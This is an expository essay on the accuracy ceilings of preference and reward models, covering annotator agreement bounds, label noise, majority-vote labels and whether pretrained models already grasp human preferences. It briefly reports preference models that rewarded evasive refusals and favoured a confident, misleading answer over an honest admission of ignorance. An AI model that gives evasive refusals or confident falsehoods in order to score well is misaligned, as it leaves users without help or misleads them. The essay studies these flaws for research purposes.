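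*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) avoided both problems by simulating the annotators and using the same measure for people and models. In the simplest experiment, each item was a number x drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero). Each of two simulated annotators labelled the item 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and 0 otherwise. Items were close calls near zero and became clearer further from it.

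Two annotators each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the combined training labels and compared its predictions with each annotator's test labels. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 score was 0.67 against the annotators, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. Average kappa was about 0.35 between the model and the annotators and 0.16 between the two annotators.

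These results fit the bounds. Because the two labels are equally common in this experiment, the kappas correspond to about 67.5 percent accuracy and 58 percent agreement. At that agreement rate, the accuracy ceiling is at most 70 percent.

Both annotators followed the same formula, so the experiment also describes one person who labels the test items twice. A model can therefore match a person's choices more often than the person matches their own earlier choices, so even perfectly measured self-consistency would not be an upper limit on the model's accuracy.

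Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by changing four things:

- One annotator could be readier than the other to give the label 1.
- The annotators could be more consistent, so that they labelled clear items the same way nearly every time.
- The annotators could use a second piece of information that the model did not have.
- The model could answer at random in proportion to its predicted probabilities, instead of always giving the likelier label.

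The test covered all 54 combinations of settings, with 400 runs each. The model's accuracy exceeded the annotators' agreement rate in 46 of them. In seven of the eight exceptions, the model answered at random. A preference model always picks the response with the higher score, so the 27 combinations in which the model did not answer at random are more relevant to it. The model's accuracy exceeded the agreement rate in 26 of those. The exception was the combination in which the missing information mattered most and the annotators shared the same standard and applied it most consistently.

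The model's lead grew when the annotators had different standards, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator, on average, than the annotators were to each other. It also kept its lead in a case the researchers considered realistic, where the annotators had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different standards, and the model lacked some of their information.

The simulations are much simpler than preference judgements, because a single number determines most of each label and the model has the right kind of formula to predict it. They show that a good enough model will beat the agreement rate under a wide range of conditions, but they don't show whether a particular preference model is good enough.

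Richie and colleagues suggest several reasons why people kept believing that the agreement rate limits accuracy. For many years, most models scored below the agreement rate. Accuracy and agreement also tend to rise together (their correlation was 0.48 in the simplest simulation), so agreement can look like a limit when it only predicts accuracy. The belief also makes models seem better than they are, and it can lead researchers to waste money. Researchers built SimLex-999, a widely used word-similarity dataset, partly because models had reached the agreement rate on older datasets, where they may still have had room to improve.

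### When the bounds do not apply

The derivation assumes that the agreement rate and the test labels come from the same large pool of annotators. The 63 percent figure for the HH data is not an agreement rate of this kind, so the upper bound of 75.5 percent does not apply to that data. The crowdworkers could still agree perfectly among themselves, in which case the highest possible accuracy against their labels would be 100 percent.

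The lower bound still holds, because the researchers can be treated as a ranker. They matched 63 percent of the crowdworkers' labels, so the highest possible accuracy against those labels must be at least 63 percent, within the sampling error of about 5 points. An upper bound requires an agreement rate among the crowdworkers. If that rate is between 60 and 75 percent, as results from other projects suggest, the upper bound is between 72 and 85 percent.

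Every ceiling is specific to a particular group of annotators. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates one for ratings of how safe streets look, and notes that it limits agreement with the people sampled, not with "some idealised universal perceiver". Inoshita adds that the ceiling depends on the instructions, the information available to the annotators and the labels they can use.

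A small pool of annotators raises the ceiling slightly. The formula q² + (1 − q)² allows the same person to be drawn twice, but agreement studies compare two different people. If K people contribute equally, replacing the agreement rate A with (1 + (K − 1)A)/K corrects for this. With 20 people and 63 percent agreement, the highest possible ceiling rises from 75.5 to 77.2 percent. The HH data are close to this case, since about twenty workers supplied most of the labels.

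A ranker can also exceed the ceiling if it can identify who supplied a label. A model trained on many HH conversations by the same worker might detect that worker's writing style and associate it with a preference for short answers. It could then predict the worker's choice even where most people would choose differently.

Dropping the weakest preferences from the HH data may have a similar effect, because the remaining labels are probably easier to predict than the choice of a random second person. An agreement rate measured with random second annotators would then underestimate the highest possible accuracy.

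### Shared biases

The bounds apply to how often the ranker matches human labels, so they still hold if all the annotators share a bias. But a high score then doesn't show that the ranker picks the better response.

*Structured Credal Learning* (2026) sets out a standard model in which this problem does not arise. Each item has a true label, and each annotator reports it with a fixed error rate below 50 percent. Their mistakes are independent, so two annotators disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong:

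disagreement rate = ε₁(1 − ε₂) + ε₂(1 − ε₁)

If one annotator is wrong 10 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, they disagree on 34 percent of items. In this model, the response that most annotators in a large pool prefer is always the correct one, so the ranker that best predicts the annotators is also always right.

Suppose that on 20 percent of pairs every annotator prefers a confident but false response to the better one, and that on the rest 75 percent of annotators choose the better response. The agreement rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 70 percent. A ranker that has learned the annotators' bias scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80 percent. A ranker that always picks the better response scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent, which is 20 points lower, because it is marked wrong on every pair where the annotators preferred the false response.

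*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for a different task, shows how researchers can watch for this. It contains recordings of Tamil phone calls, labelled according to whether the speaker has finished. One listener checked 197 clips, and from these the paper estimates that 97.1 percent of the labels are correct. It notes that a model could score much higher than that only by reproducing the labellers' mistakes, which is possible only if those mistakes follow a pattern. The paper's best model scored 86.13 percent, so this was not yet a concern. The check was also fallible, since three of the listener's 197 judgements turned out to be wrong.

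### Majority-vote labels

Some datasets label each pair with the majority choice of several annotators. This raises the highest possible accuracy, because a majority chooses the less popular response less often than a single annotator does. If a single annotator chooses the more popular response with probability q, a majority of three chooses it with probability 3q² − 2q³. For a pair that splits annotators 75.5 to 24.5, this is 84.9 percent, and with five annotators it rises to 90.2 percent.

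Majority voting widens the range of possible ceilings. The lowest possible ceiling does not change, because the majority on an evenly split pair is still equally likely to favor either option. With a majority of three, the highest possible ceiling is 9 to 10 points higher than with single labels, reaching about 81, 85, 91 and 94 percent at agreement rates of 60, 63, 70 and 75 percent.

A person's score against majority labels is an even poorer guide to the highest possible accuracy than the agreement rate between two people. If annotators split 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair, one annotator matches the majority of three others only 68 percent of the time, while the best ranker matches it 85 percent of the time. A model can therefore score above the "single-rater ceiling" if it predicts a panel's typical choice better than one designer does.

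Accuracy on the HH data, which have one label per pair, should therefore not be compared directly with accuracy on a benchmark that uses majority labels. The same model could score 10 points higher on the benchmark without being any better at predicting preferences. For this reason, Inoshita defines separate tests for a single random annotator and a majority vote.

### Accuracy against an unobserved truth

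The ceiling limits how often a ranker can match the labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) instead addresses how often a model is right when the correct answers are unknown. Its method can show that a model is right more often than the average annotator by comparing an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy with a lower limit on the model's.

The limit on annotators starts from the fact that two people who are both right must agree. Xu and colleagues assume that an annotator is at least as likely to be right when another annotator is right as in general. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies, so for two equally accurate annotators:

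accuracy² ≤ A, and therefore accuracy ≤ √A

For a larger group, the limit on average accuracy is the square root of the average agreement rate. At 63 percent agreement, the limit is 79.4 percent.

The method works for any number of labels, but it ignores cases in which two people agree because both are wrong. These cases are common when there are only two options, so preference pairs allow a tighter upper limit on accuracy. A perfect ranker would always choose the correct answer, and it cannot match the annotators more often than the ceiling. The average annotator is therefore right at most 75.5 percent of the time.

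Xu and colleagues use the model's rate of agreement with the combined human labels as a lower bound on its accuracy. They assume that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong one. Cases in which the model is right and the humans are wrong are then at least as common as cases in which both make the same mistake, so the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement rate. If that rate is above the upper limit for annotators, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

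Xu and colleagues tested the assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which people had to find the most common colour or shape in an image of 20 to 40 objects. Ten crowdworkers labelled 100 images for each task. On the shape task, annotators were right 54.2 percent of the time overall and 58.6 percent when another annotator was right, as the first assumption requires. When the reference label was wrong, the weaker of two models gave the correct shape 57.9 percent of the time and the stronger one 89.5 percent.

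They then applied the method to published results on two language tasks. The limit for annotators was 93.9 percent when deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a 2020 model called StructBERT scored 97.1 percent. The limit was 87.9 percent when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and a model called SemBERT scored 91.9 percent.

SemBERT and StructBERT had leads of similar size. With 10,000 test items, Xu and colleagues were more than 99.9 percent confident that SemBERT beat the average annotator, but for StructBERT, which had 1,821 test items, they were at most 62 percent confident.

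The method cannot certify a preference model from single labels. At 63 percent agreement, a model would have to score above 79.4 percent to be certified, but no ranker can score above 75.5 percent. The same problem arises at every agreement rate A below 100 percent, because the required score, √A, is always higher than the highest possible ceiling. Majority labels make certification possible, since the ceiling for a majority of three can be as high as 84.9 percent at 63 percent agreement.

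The assumption about the model's mistakes is a larger obstacle, because a trained preference model learns directly from annotators' choices and may well repeat their errors. The models in the shape and colour tasks detected and counted objects, so they had little opportunity to pick up human habits. In the earlier example with the confident false responses, the ranker that learned the bias would match a majority of three on 87.5 percent of pairs but be right on only 80 percent, so its score against the labels would overstate its true accuracy.

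Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of correct answers to check the assumptions. This is feasible for preference pairs when careful checking can settle which response is better, for example when one contains a broken link or a false claim. It is much harder when the responses differ only in tone or length.

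## The view that pretrained models already hold the preference concept

Some researchers argue that pretraining alone gives a large model the preference concept. Much of what people write is a reaction to something else, such as a complaint, a review or a thank-you note, and to predict such text a model has to learn what people tend to like. Supporters point out that zero-shot accuracy rises with model size and approaches that of trained models. Label noise keeps every ranker below 100 percent accuracy, so they can attribute most of the remaining errors to the annotators, and a zero-shot ranker may capture people's preferences better than its accuracy suggests.

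### A reward model inside next-token prediction

The strongest version of the claim is a 2025 proof, described in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), that a general reward model is "already latently present" in any language model that has learned to predict the next token. The proof uses inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods for inferring which rewards would explain an expert's behaviour. It treats writing as a series of token choices and assumes that the people who wrote the training text were close to optimal.

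Before a model converts its output into probabilities, it has a raw score for each possible next token. Call this Q(s, t), where s is the text so far and t is the next token. Under the proof's assumptions, Q is the total reward a writer can expect after choosing t. The value of the text so far, V, and the reward for a single token, r, are then:

V(s) = log Σₜ exp Q(s, t)

r(s, t) = Q(s, t) − V(s + t)

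Here s + t is the text with the new token added. A token's log-probability is Q(s, t) − V(s), so when we add up the rewards over a whole response, the values in between cancel out. If later tokens count as much as earlier ones, and the value after the end of the response is zero, the result is:

total reward = log P(a|q) + V(q)

V(q) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The hidden reward model therefore ranks complete responses exactly as the likelihood rule does, with the same tendency to favor short ones.

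The assumption about writers is also doubtful for ordinary pretraining data, which contains much bad advice. A reward that explains what people write may not match what their readers prefer. The assumption is more plausible for the method in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, which starts from a model fine-tuned on high-quality writing, but even this method needs a correction from a second, general model. The case for a preference concept therefore depends on measured accuracy, and the proof adds little to it.

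### Likelihood scoring in 2021

Askell and colleagues tested pretrained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on their roughly 200 HHH comparisons. They scored responses by mutual information, which subtracts how likely a response is without the prompt. Larger models did somewhat better even with no further help.

The researchers then placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each comparison. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written the conversations ad hoc before the evaluation existed, so the conversations weren't tuned to it. Adding them significantly improved accuracy and made it rise more steeply with model size. Models with preference training later reached 86 percent accuracy on this evaluation.

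The harmlessness results support the view most strongly. The assistant doesn't resist a harmful request in any of the 14 conversations, yet the conversations also improved accuracy on the harmlessness comparisons. The models can't have learned from them which harmful requests to refuse. More likely, the conversations indicated what kind of assistant was speaking, and the models had already learned something about how such an assistant would treat a harmful request.

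An experiment on generated text suggests the same thing. Without the conversations in the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text, according to an automated detector, but toxicity appeared to fall with model size when the conversations were included. Larger models seem better at continuing both toxic and non-toxic text, so their unprompted behaviour is a poor guide to what they can represent.

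But the rise in accuracy with size also reflects general capability, which Askell and colleagues made no effort to separate from alignment when they wrote the comparisons. The models scored highest on honesty, which the researchers found ironic because the same models made things up in conversation. They thought the honesty comparisons were probably the most closely tied to capability. A model that knows more facts can pick the true response without knowing anything about what people like. With about 50 comparisons in each category, sampling error is more than 10 points in either direction, so small differences between categories mean little.

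### Multiple-choice answers in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues report in *Constitutional AI* that by 2022, models could choose the better response in well over 90 percent of the 221 original comparisons. They give this figure for "models" in general, so it can't be credited to pretraining alone. To make the test harder, they wrote 217 more comparisons, mostly about subtle kinds of harm. In some of these, the worse response is evasive and the better one is both harmless and helpful.

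Bai and colleagues used the combined set of 438 comparisons to test preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, which scored each response, against language models without that training, which answered a multiple-choice question. Accuracy rose with size for the multiple-choice models. Writing out reasoning before answering improved the larger ones, and averaging the answers from five samples of reasoning improved them slightly more. Bai and colleagues plotted these accuracies without stating them in the text, and concluded that the trends "suggest that models larger than 52B will be competitive" with trained preference models.

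Not all of the multiple-choice results come from pretrained models, although the plot's caption describes them that way. According to the text, the researchers used either a pretrained model or one trained with human feedback on helpfulness. They used the helpfulness-trained model for written reasoning elsewhere in the paper, so the results with reasoning on the 438 comparisons probably come from it. If so, only the lower results without reasoning show what a model can do from pretraining alone. The helpfulness-trained model was trained without human labels for harmlessness, so its judgements of harm must still have come largely from outside its training on human feedback.

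Label noise is a weak explanation for the errors on this test. The researchers wrote the comparisons and chose the better responses themselves, so the rate at which crowdworkers agree does not limit accuracy on it. If the researchers applied their standard consistently, a ranker using the same standard could score close to 100 percent.

The trained preference models were at a disadvantage, though. They had learned from crowdworkers, who in an earlier check agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63 percent of pairs. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the crowdworkers' labels had taught the preference models to reward evasive responses, which are the worse answer in some of the new comparisons. The multiple-choice models received principles and worked examples that the researchers had written. One principle is to choose the less harmful response, but not one that is "too preachy,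 obnoxious, or overly-reactive".

The narrowing gap may therefore reflect a difference in standards as well as the models' knowledge. The narrowing shows that a large model can apply a standard described to it, which requires some grasp of words such as "harmful" and "polite", but predicting what a crowdworker will choose is a different task.

The 52-billion-parameter model was also reasonably well calibrated on the HHH comparisons, which supports the view more directly. When it gave an answer a probability of 70 percent, that answer was right about 70 percent of the time. A model that relied on superficial cues could be accurate on easy comparisons but would be less likely to assign suitable probabilities to hard ones.

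### AI labels compared with human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested a zero-shot ranker against ordinary annotators' choices. The paper is about reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's labels replace human ones. They asked Google's PaLM 2 model which response was better in pairs from the HH data and in pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Google had instruction-tuned this version of PaLM 2, training it on examples of tasks with good answers, but had not trained it with reinforcement learning.

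With the best prompt for each task, the largest PaLM 2 matched the annotator on 72.1 percent of harmlessness pairs, the same as reward models trained on human labels. It trailed the reward models slightly on summaries (78.0 against 79.3 percent) and by about 7 points on helpfulness (69.1 against 76.0 percent).

However, the two kinds of ranker differed in size and in the pairs they were tested on. The prompted model was the largest version of PaLM 2, while the reward models started from the smallest. On summaries, the smallest version scored only 62.7 percent when prompted, against 79.3 percent after training on human labels. For summaries, the researchers also tested the prompted model only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident, which probably raised its score.

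That 17-point difference is partly an elicitation problem. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, the smallest model chose the same position both times on 56 percent of pairs, compared with 18 percent for the largest. Still, while a large prompted model can come close to a small trained one, the results don't show how close it would come to a trained model of its own size.

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. If the model had to learn the annotators' standard, examples should help. Compared with no examples, two examples raised accuracy on harmlessness from 69.4 to 72.1 percent, but lowered it on helpfulness from 67.8 to 66.8 percent and on summaries from 76.1 to 75.7 percent. The researchers suggested that the model may already understand the latter two tasks well enough for examples to be unhelpful or distracting. This fits the view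 that the model already holds the concept, although two examples could hardly teach it much about the tastes of crowdworkers as a group.

The researchers then used each kind of label to train assistants. For helpfulness, a reward model trained on PaLM 2's labels matched 67.8 percent of held-out human labels, 8 points less than one trained on human labels. Yet when people compared the resulting assistants, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 52 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from 50 percent. For harmlessness, people judged 88 percent of responses from the assistant trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76 percent for the one trained on human labels.

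A supporter of the view could argue that the extra 8 points of accuracy came from learning the original annotators' quirks, which made no difference to anyone else. But the assistants' quality may not depend much on the reward model's accuracy. In one comparison on summaries, a reward model with 77.9 percent accuracy produced a worse assistant than one with 74.2 percent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, accepts that AI labels can match human ones on summaries and dialogue, but warns that an AI judge's bias and overconfidence can distort what the assistant learns.

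### Later judges on the same data

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, tested ten prompted models on 1,000 test pairs each for summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. In one method, the model chose between the two responses, and the researchers averaged its accuracy over both orders. In the other, the model scored each response separately, and the higher-scoring response counted as its choice. The table shows results for three of the models next to the 2023 results.

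| Source | Ranker | Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2, largest | Choice, best prompt | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2, smallest | Trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2 7B | Choice | 65.7% | 66.4% | 61.4% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2 7B | Separate scores | 67.3% | 72.1% | 61.9% |
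| He and colleagues | GPT-4 | Choice | 72.9% | 73.7% | 55.6% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4 | Separate scores | 76.1% | 73.8% | 79.1% |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | Choice | 72.8% | 68.1% | 60.3% |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | Separate scores | 79.3% | 74.3% | 81.6% |

The best prompted model scores within sampling error of the reward model from 2023 on helpfulness and more than 9 points above it on harmlessness. That reward model is small and old, so a current one might well do better, but the prompted models have clearly improved.

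GPT-4 does barely better than guessing on harmlessness when it has to choose between responses, but its accuracy is 23 points higher when it scores them separately. This supports the argument that low zero-shot accuracy often reflects poor elicitation. A researcher who had tried only the first method could easily have concluded that GPT-4 had no usable idea of what annotators consider harmful.

When models scored responses separately, moving from the 7-billion to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 raised accuracy by 12 points on harmlessness but only about 1 point on helpfulness. All ten models were between 68 and 74 percent accurate on helpfulness, though they came from several developers and varied greatly in size. They could all be close to the accuracy ceiling, or they could all misjudge what crowdworkers found helpful in the same way.

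### Are the remaining errors label noise?

Label noise lowers the accuracy of both zero-shot and trained rankers, so it can't by itself explain why one does better than the other on the same pairs. If a trained model reaches 76 percent on helpfulness, the highest accuracy the noisy labels allow must be at least about 76 percent. A zero-shot ranker at 69 percent on similar pairs therefore loses about 7 points to errors that a better ranker could avoid. The trained model may have gained some of those points by learning the habits of the twenty or so workers who supplied most of the HH labels, but random noise can't account for all of them.

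Prompted and trained models can score the same on harmlessness while both are still below the limit set by label noise. The prompted and trained PaLM 2 models both scored 72.1 percent in 2023, but a later model scored 81.6 percent on the same dataset in 2025. If the two samples of pairs were similar and the later model had not seen the labels, this implies that about 9 points of the earlier errors were avoidable.

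For summaries, Lee and colleagues compared the prompted model's 78 percent accuracy with the 73 to 77 percent agreement rate among annotators, and took this as a sign that the model performed well in absolute terms. But with that agreement rate, the ceiling on accuracy could be as high as 84 to 87 percent. The agreement rate also covered the whole dataset, while the model was tested only on pairs with confident labels, where people probably agree more often.

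*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a more direct check. The researchers took 50 of the RewardBench items that their ten best reward models most often got wrong and had three doctoral students in language processing relabel each one. They report 98 percent agreement, which they take as confirmation of the benchmark's labels. So almost all of the models' most common mistakes were real. This shows that researchers need to relabel the pairs that models get wrong before they blame the annotators. The labels in the HH data may not be as reliable, though, because RewardBench tends to use pairs with an obvious contrast.

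### Prior training and leaked labels

Every model that He and colleagues tested was an instruction-tuned or chat version, and developers usually train such models on human preferences. A high score may therefore come from that training. The harmlessness pairs apparently triggered safeguards that the two Llama 3 models had learned in safety training, and the models gave so many invalid answers that the researchers could not report a result.

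*LegalRewardBench* calls Alibaba's Qwen-3 "zero-shot", but for such models the term means only that nobody fine-tuned them to act as judges. Even PaLM 2 in Lee and colleagues' experiment had learned from answers that someone had judged to be good.

A model may also have seen the test data. Anthropic has published the HH data and the comparisons from *Constitutional AI*, and the original HHH evaluation is part of BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests. All were online before developers trained the models of 2024. A model that had memorised some of the labels could score above the accuracy ceiling. It is unknown whether any of these judges memorised any labels. Researchers could test for this by collecting new pairs from similar annotators and checking whether the model's accuracy falls on them.

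Newer benchmarks avoid some of these problems, but not all of their labels come from human annotators. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), GPT-4 decided the correct answers to some of RewardBench's harder chat items, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. By then, the best models had already passed 95 percent on RewardBench. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), several language models judge the responses to factual questions, and programs check the responses to instructions with precise requirements. These may be good ways to find the better response, but accuracy on such labels doesn't measure how often a model agrees with a human annotator.

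A test set can also influence a model without being in its training data. *J1* (2025), which trains models to reason before judging, selects the version of its judge with the best overall accuracy on RewardBench and then reports results on the same benchmark. Its other tests, which include 10,200 human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena with responses from 20 models, are less exposed to this problem. On some benchmarks, it counts a judgment as correct only if the judge picks the right response with the two responses shown in either order. Random guessing then scores 25 percent instead of 50, so these results can't be compared directly with ordinary preference accuracy.

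### Results from pretrained models

Evidence from models with no preference training avoids the first of these objections. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, used a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, well above the size at which Anthropic's earlier trends had suggested parity. For each of 97,706 questions designed to draw out traits such as a desire for power or self-preservation, the model chose between two responses according to one of nine principles about what is good for humanity. They then trained a preference model of the same size on these choices.

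They tested the resulting preference model on 500 harmlessness pairs that four crowdworkers had independently labelled the same way. It was more accurate than a preference model trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness, and they report that it maintained its performance on the 438 comparisons. The training questions focused on worrying traits in AI systems, and none of the nine principles mentioned insults or crime. Yet the model learned to recognise ordinary harmful responses, which is hard to explain unless pretraining had already supplied much of the idea of harmfulness.

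Label noise should matter little on these 500 pairs. Suppose two crowdworkers agree on 63 percent of all pairs, and crowdworkers as a group split 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair. Four of them would be unanimous on about a third of the pairs, and the best ranker would match 99 percent of the unanimous labels. If crowdworkers were instead always unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best ranker would still match 87 percent. However, unanimous pairs are probably easier than most, so the result is weaker evidence about close calls.

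Accuracy also depended on the wording of the principles. Kundu and colleagues trained another preference model using principles about five specific traits, and it did notably worse than the one trained on human feedback. When they kept the same questions and responses but changed the principles to ones about humanity, accuracy improved on both tests. With the narrower principles, larger preference models were better at spotting the five traits but less accurate on the crowdworkers' pairs. A pretrained model may have the relevant knowledge, but a developer still has to choose principles that draw on it.

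Moreover, the researchers tested a preference model trained on the pretrained model's answers, rather than the pretrained model itself. This extra training may matter, because Wen and colleagues also got their good results by fine-tuning pretrained models on self-generated labels, not by prompting alone. In both projects, a model became a good judge without human preference labels, which is the best evidence for the view. But neither project shows that a pretrained model can reliably pick the response people prefer when simply asked.

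## The view that training supplies what zero-shot models lack

Preference training may do more than bring out a concept the model already learned in pretraining. The case for this view starts from the accuracy gap between trained and zero-shot models on the same pairs. Label noise can't explain that gap, but the trained model may just have learned the habits of the people who labelled its training data, which would raise its accuracy only on those people's labels. The best evidence for the view is therefore an accuracy gain that also appears on other people's labels.

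### More labels and larger models

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained preference models of seven sizes on the HH data, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the model's size and of the number of comparisons. The trend was cleanest for models trained only on helpfulness, for which the researchers give a rough formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

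P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons in the training data. With natural logarithms, the formula gives these accuracies for the smallest and largest models:

| Parameters | 8,000 comparisons | 80,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 62.3% | 65.7% |
| 52 billion | 68.1% | 71.5% |

Doubling the number of comparisons adds about 1 point of accuracy, and accuracy was still rising at 80,000 labels. If training only had to select a concept the model already held, one might expect accuracy to level off after a few thousand.

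The same figures also fit the opposing view. The largest model scores 18 points above chance after training on 8,000 comparisons, and training on 80,000 raises that only to 21.5. Some of the later gain may come from learning individual workers' tastes, since the same people labeled the training and test data. The largest model is also about 6 points more accurate than the smallest when both are trained on the same labels, so the value of the labels depends on the pretrained network.

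Bai and colleagues trained the models on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia after ordinary pretraining and before training on human labels. The accuracy at 8,000 comparisons therefore partly reflects whatever the models learned about preferences from this extra stage.

The formula doesn't extend to every kind of preference. When the researchers trained models on OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, the learning curves changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suggested this might be because a 6-billion-parameter model had generated the summaries.

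### Labels from other people

The HHH evaluation tests whether the gain from training on crowdworkers' data carries over to comparisons that Anthropic's researchers wrote and labelled themselves. The preference models reached 86 percent accuracy, greatly outperforming plain language models, including models prompted with the researchers' example conversations and models fine-tuned to behave as if they had that prompt. Bai and colleagues concluded that the crowdworkers' data had "taught preference models the desired lessons".

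This is the strongest result for the view. The preference models learned from crowdworkers, who agreed with the researchers on only about 63 percent of a sample of HH pairs. If the models had learned only the workers' quirks, training would not have helped them match the researchers. With about 200 comparisons, the sampling error on the 86 percent figure is about 5 points.

The models also beat the mean human score of 75 percent, but that doesn't show that they judged better than people can. The majority choice of several people might well have matched the researchers more often than the average person did.

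The comparison with plain language models has a weakness, because the models differed in both preference training and scoring method. The researchers scored the plain models by likelihood, while the preference models had a trained scoring head. Anthropic later reported accuracy of well over 90 percent on the same comparisons. That result can't be credited to pretraining alone, but much of the original gap may still be due to the use of likelihood.

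Another test used questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers vote on answers. Bai and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on Python code and trained it further with reinforcement learning to write responses that a preference model scored highly. After this training, the gap in average log-probability between popular and unpopular answers was wider. But the preference models had already had some training in this kind of judgement, on data from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow.

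Preference models trained mainly on the helpfulness half of the HH data did much worse than chance on the harmlessness half, and the reverse was also true. This is likely because the most helpful response to a harmful request is often to comply. The result shows how much the labels matter and limits the claim that preference training teaches a general sense of the better response, since a model with such a sense should not fall far below chance on either half.

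Training on both kinds of data solved most of the problem, and an uneven mixture affected larger models less. When the researchers gave errors on harmlessness ten times their usual weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4 percent in the smallest model but only 1.5 percent in the largest.

### Confident errors about honesty

On three of the HHH comparisons, the largest preference model gave a much higher score to a thorough, well-written response that contained misleading information than to the intended answer, which was an honest statement of ignorance.

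In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response apologises for not knowing and suggests Google. The other claims to have searched Google and gives several paragraphs about the Electoral College, which wrongly state that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of their votes. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes. The preference model strongly favoured the second response.

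Bai and colleagues suggest that the example was too unlike the training data, because researchers had written the misleading response and the training pairs contained only text from models. The labels may also have contributed, because the researchers didn't expect the crowdworkers to check many facts. A worker who doesn't know the number of electors would probably choose the detailed answer over an apology.

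If so, the model may have predicted the workers' choices correctly and still been wrong by the researchers' standard. Training would then have given it something a zero-shot ranker lacks, a preference for answers that look well informed. This preference would raise accuracy on the HH data and lower it on data where someone had checked the facts.

### Zero-shot labels for 720 HH pairs

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested much newer models on the HH data and found that the models' choices differed significantly from people's. Two people judged each of 360 helpfulness pairs and 360 harmlessness pairs. The 33 annotators were students on a graduate computer science course, who had an hour of training and deliberately general instructions to judge the "quality" of the responses.

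Each annotator did two tasks at different times. In one, they chose the better response or "no preference" and said how large the difference was. In the other, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived a preference from the ratings. For direct choices, agreement between two annotators was 59 percent on the strict count and 81 percent on the lenient one. For preferences derived from ratings, it was 54 percent and 86 percent.

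The same person's answers in the two tasks strictly matched only 60 percent of the time, hardly more often than two people's direct choices did. The way the researchers asked the question therefore affected the labels about as much as who answered it.

The researchers then obtained labels from language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their first method used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text:

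perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The researchers counted the response with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, so the method ranks responses in the same order as length-normalised likelihood. They converted the differences in perplexity to the five-point scale used for the human choices and treated the smallest 20 percent as "no preference". They tested eight models, from GPT-2 Large (0.7 billion parameters) to Llama 3.1 8B, and included pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three of them.

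Agreement with people was moderate and rose with model size, but stayed below the agreement between annotators. The perplexity labels matched direct choices better than preferences derived from ratings. Instruction tuning made a marginal difference, except for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model.

The second method was to ask four instruction-tuned models to rate single responses or choose between two, using the same scales as the annotators. The 1-billion-parameter model's labels did not correlate with the human ones. For the other three, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.25, weaker than for perplexity. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with size, since the Mistral model did better than the slightly larger Llama.

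Noise in the human labels can't explain such low correlations. On the graded choices, the two annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.43, and this version of kappa behaves much like a correlation. The researchers compared the models with the average of the two annotators, which is less noisy than either one alone. A ranker that captured what the annotators had in common should therefore have correlated with that average at least as well as the annotators did with each other.

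### Missing concept or poor elicitation?

These results support the view only if the methods adequately measured what the models had learned. Perplexity depends mainly on how predictable the wording is, so it would select the dry-cleaner answer in the stained-shirt example, as length-normalised likelihood did.

Bai and colleagues had already found evidence that likelihoods don't always reflect what a model has learned. They trained an assistant by reinforcement learning against a preference model trained on all of their data. During training, they checked how often the assistant assigned a higher average log-probability to the better response in held-out pairs. This accuracy stayed below that of the preference models, and on harmlessness it didn't seem to improve at all. They thought this might mean their training method could be improved. Either way, a model can write responses that people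 like without assigning higher likelihood to the responses that people choose.

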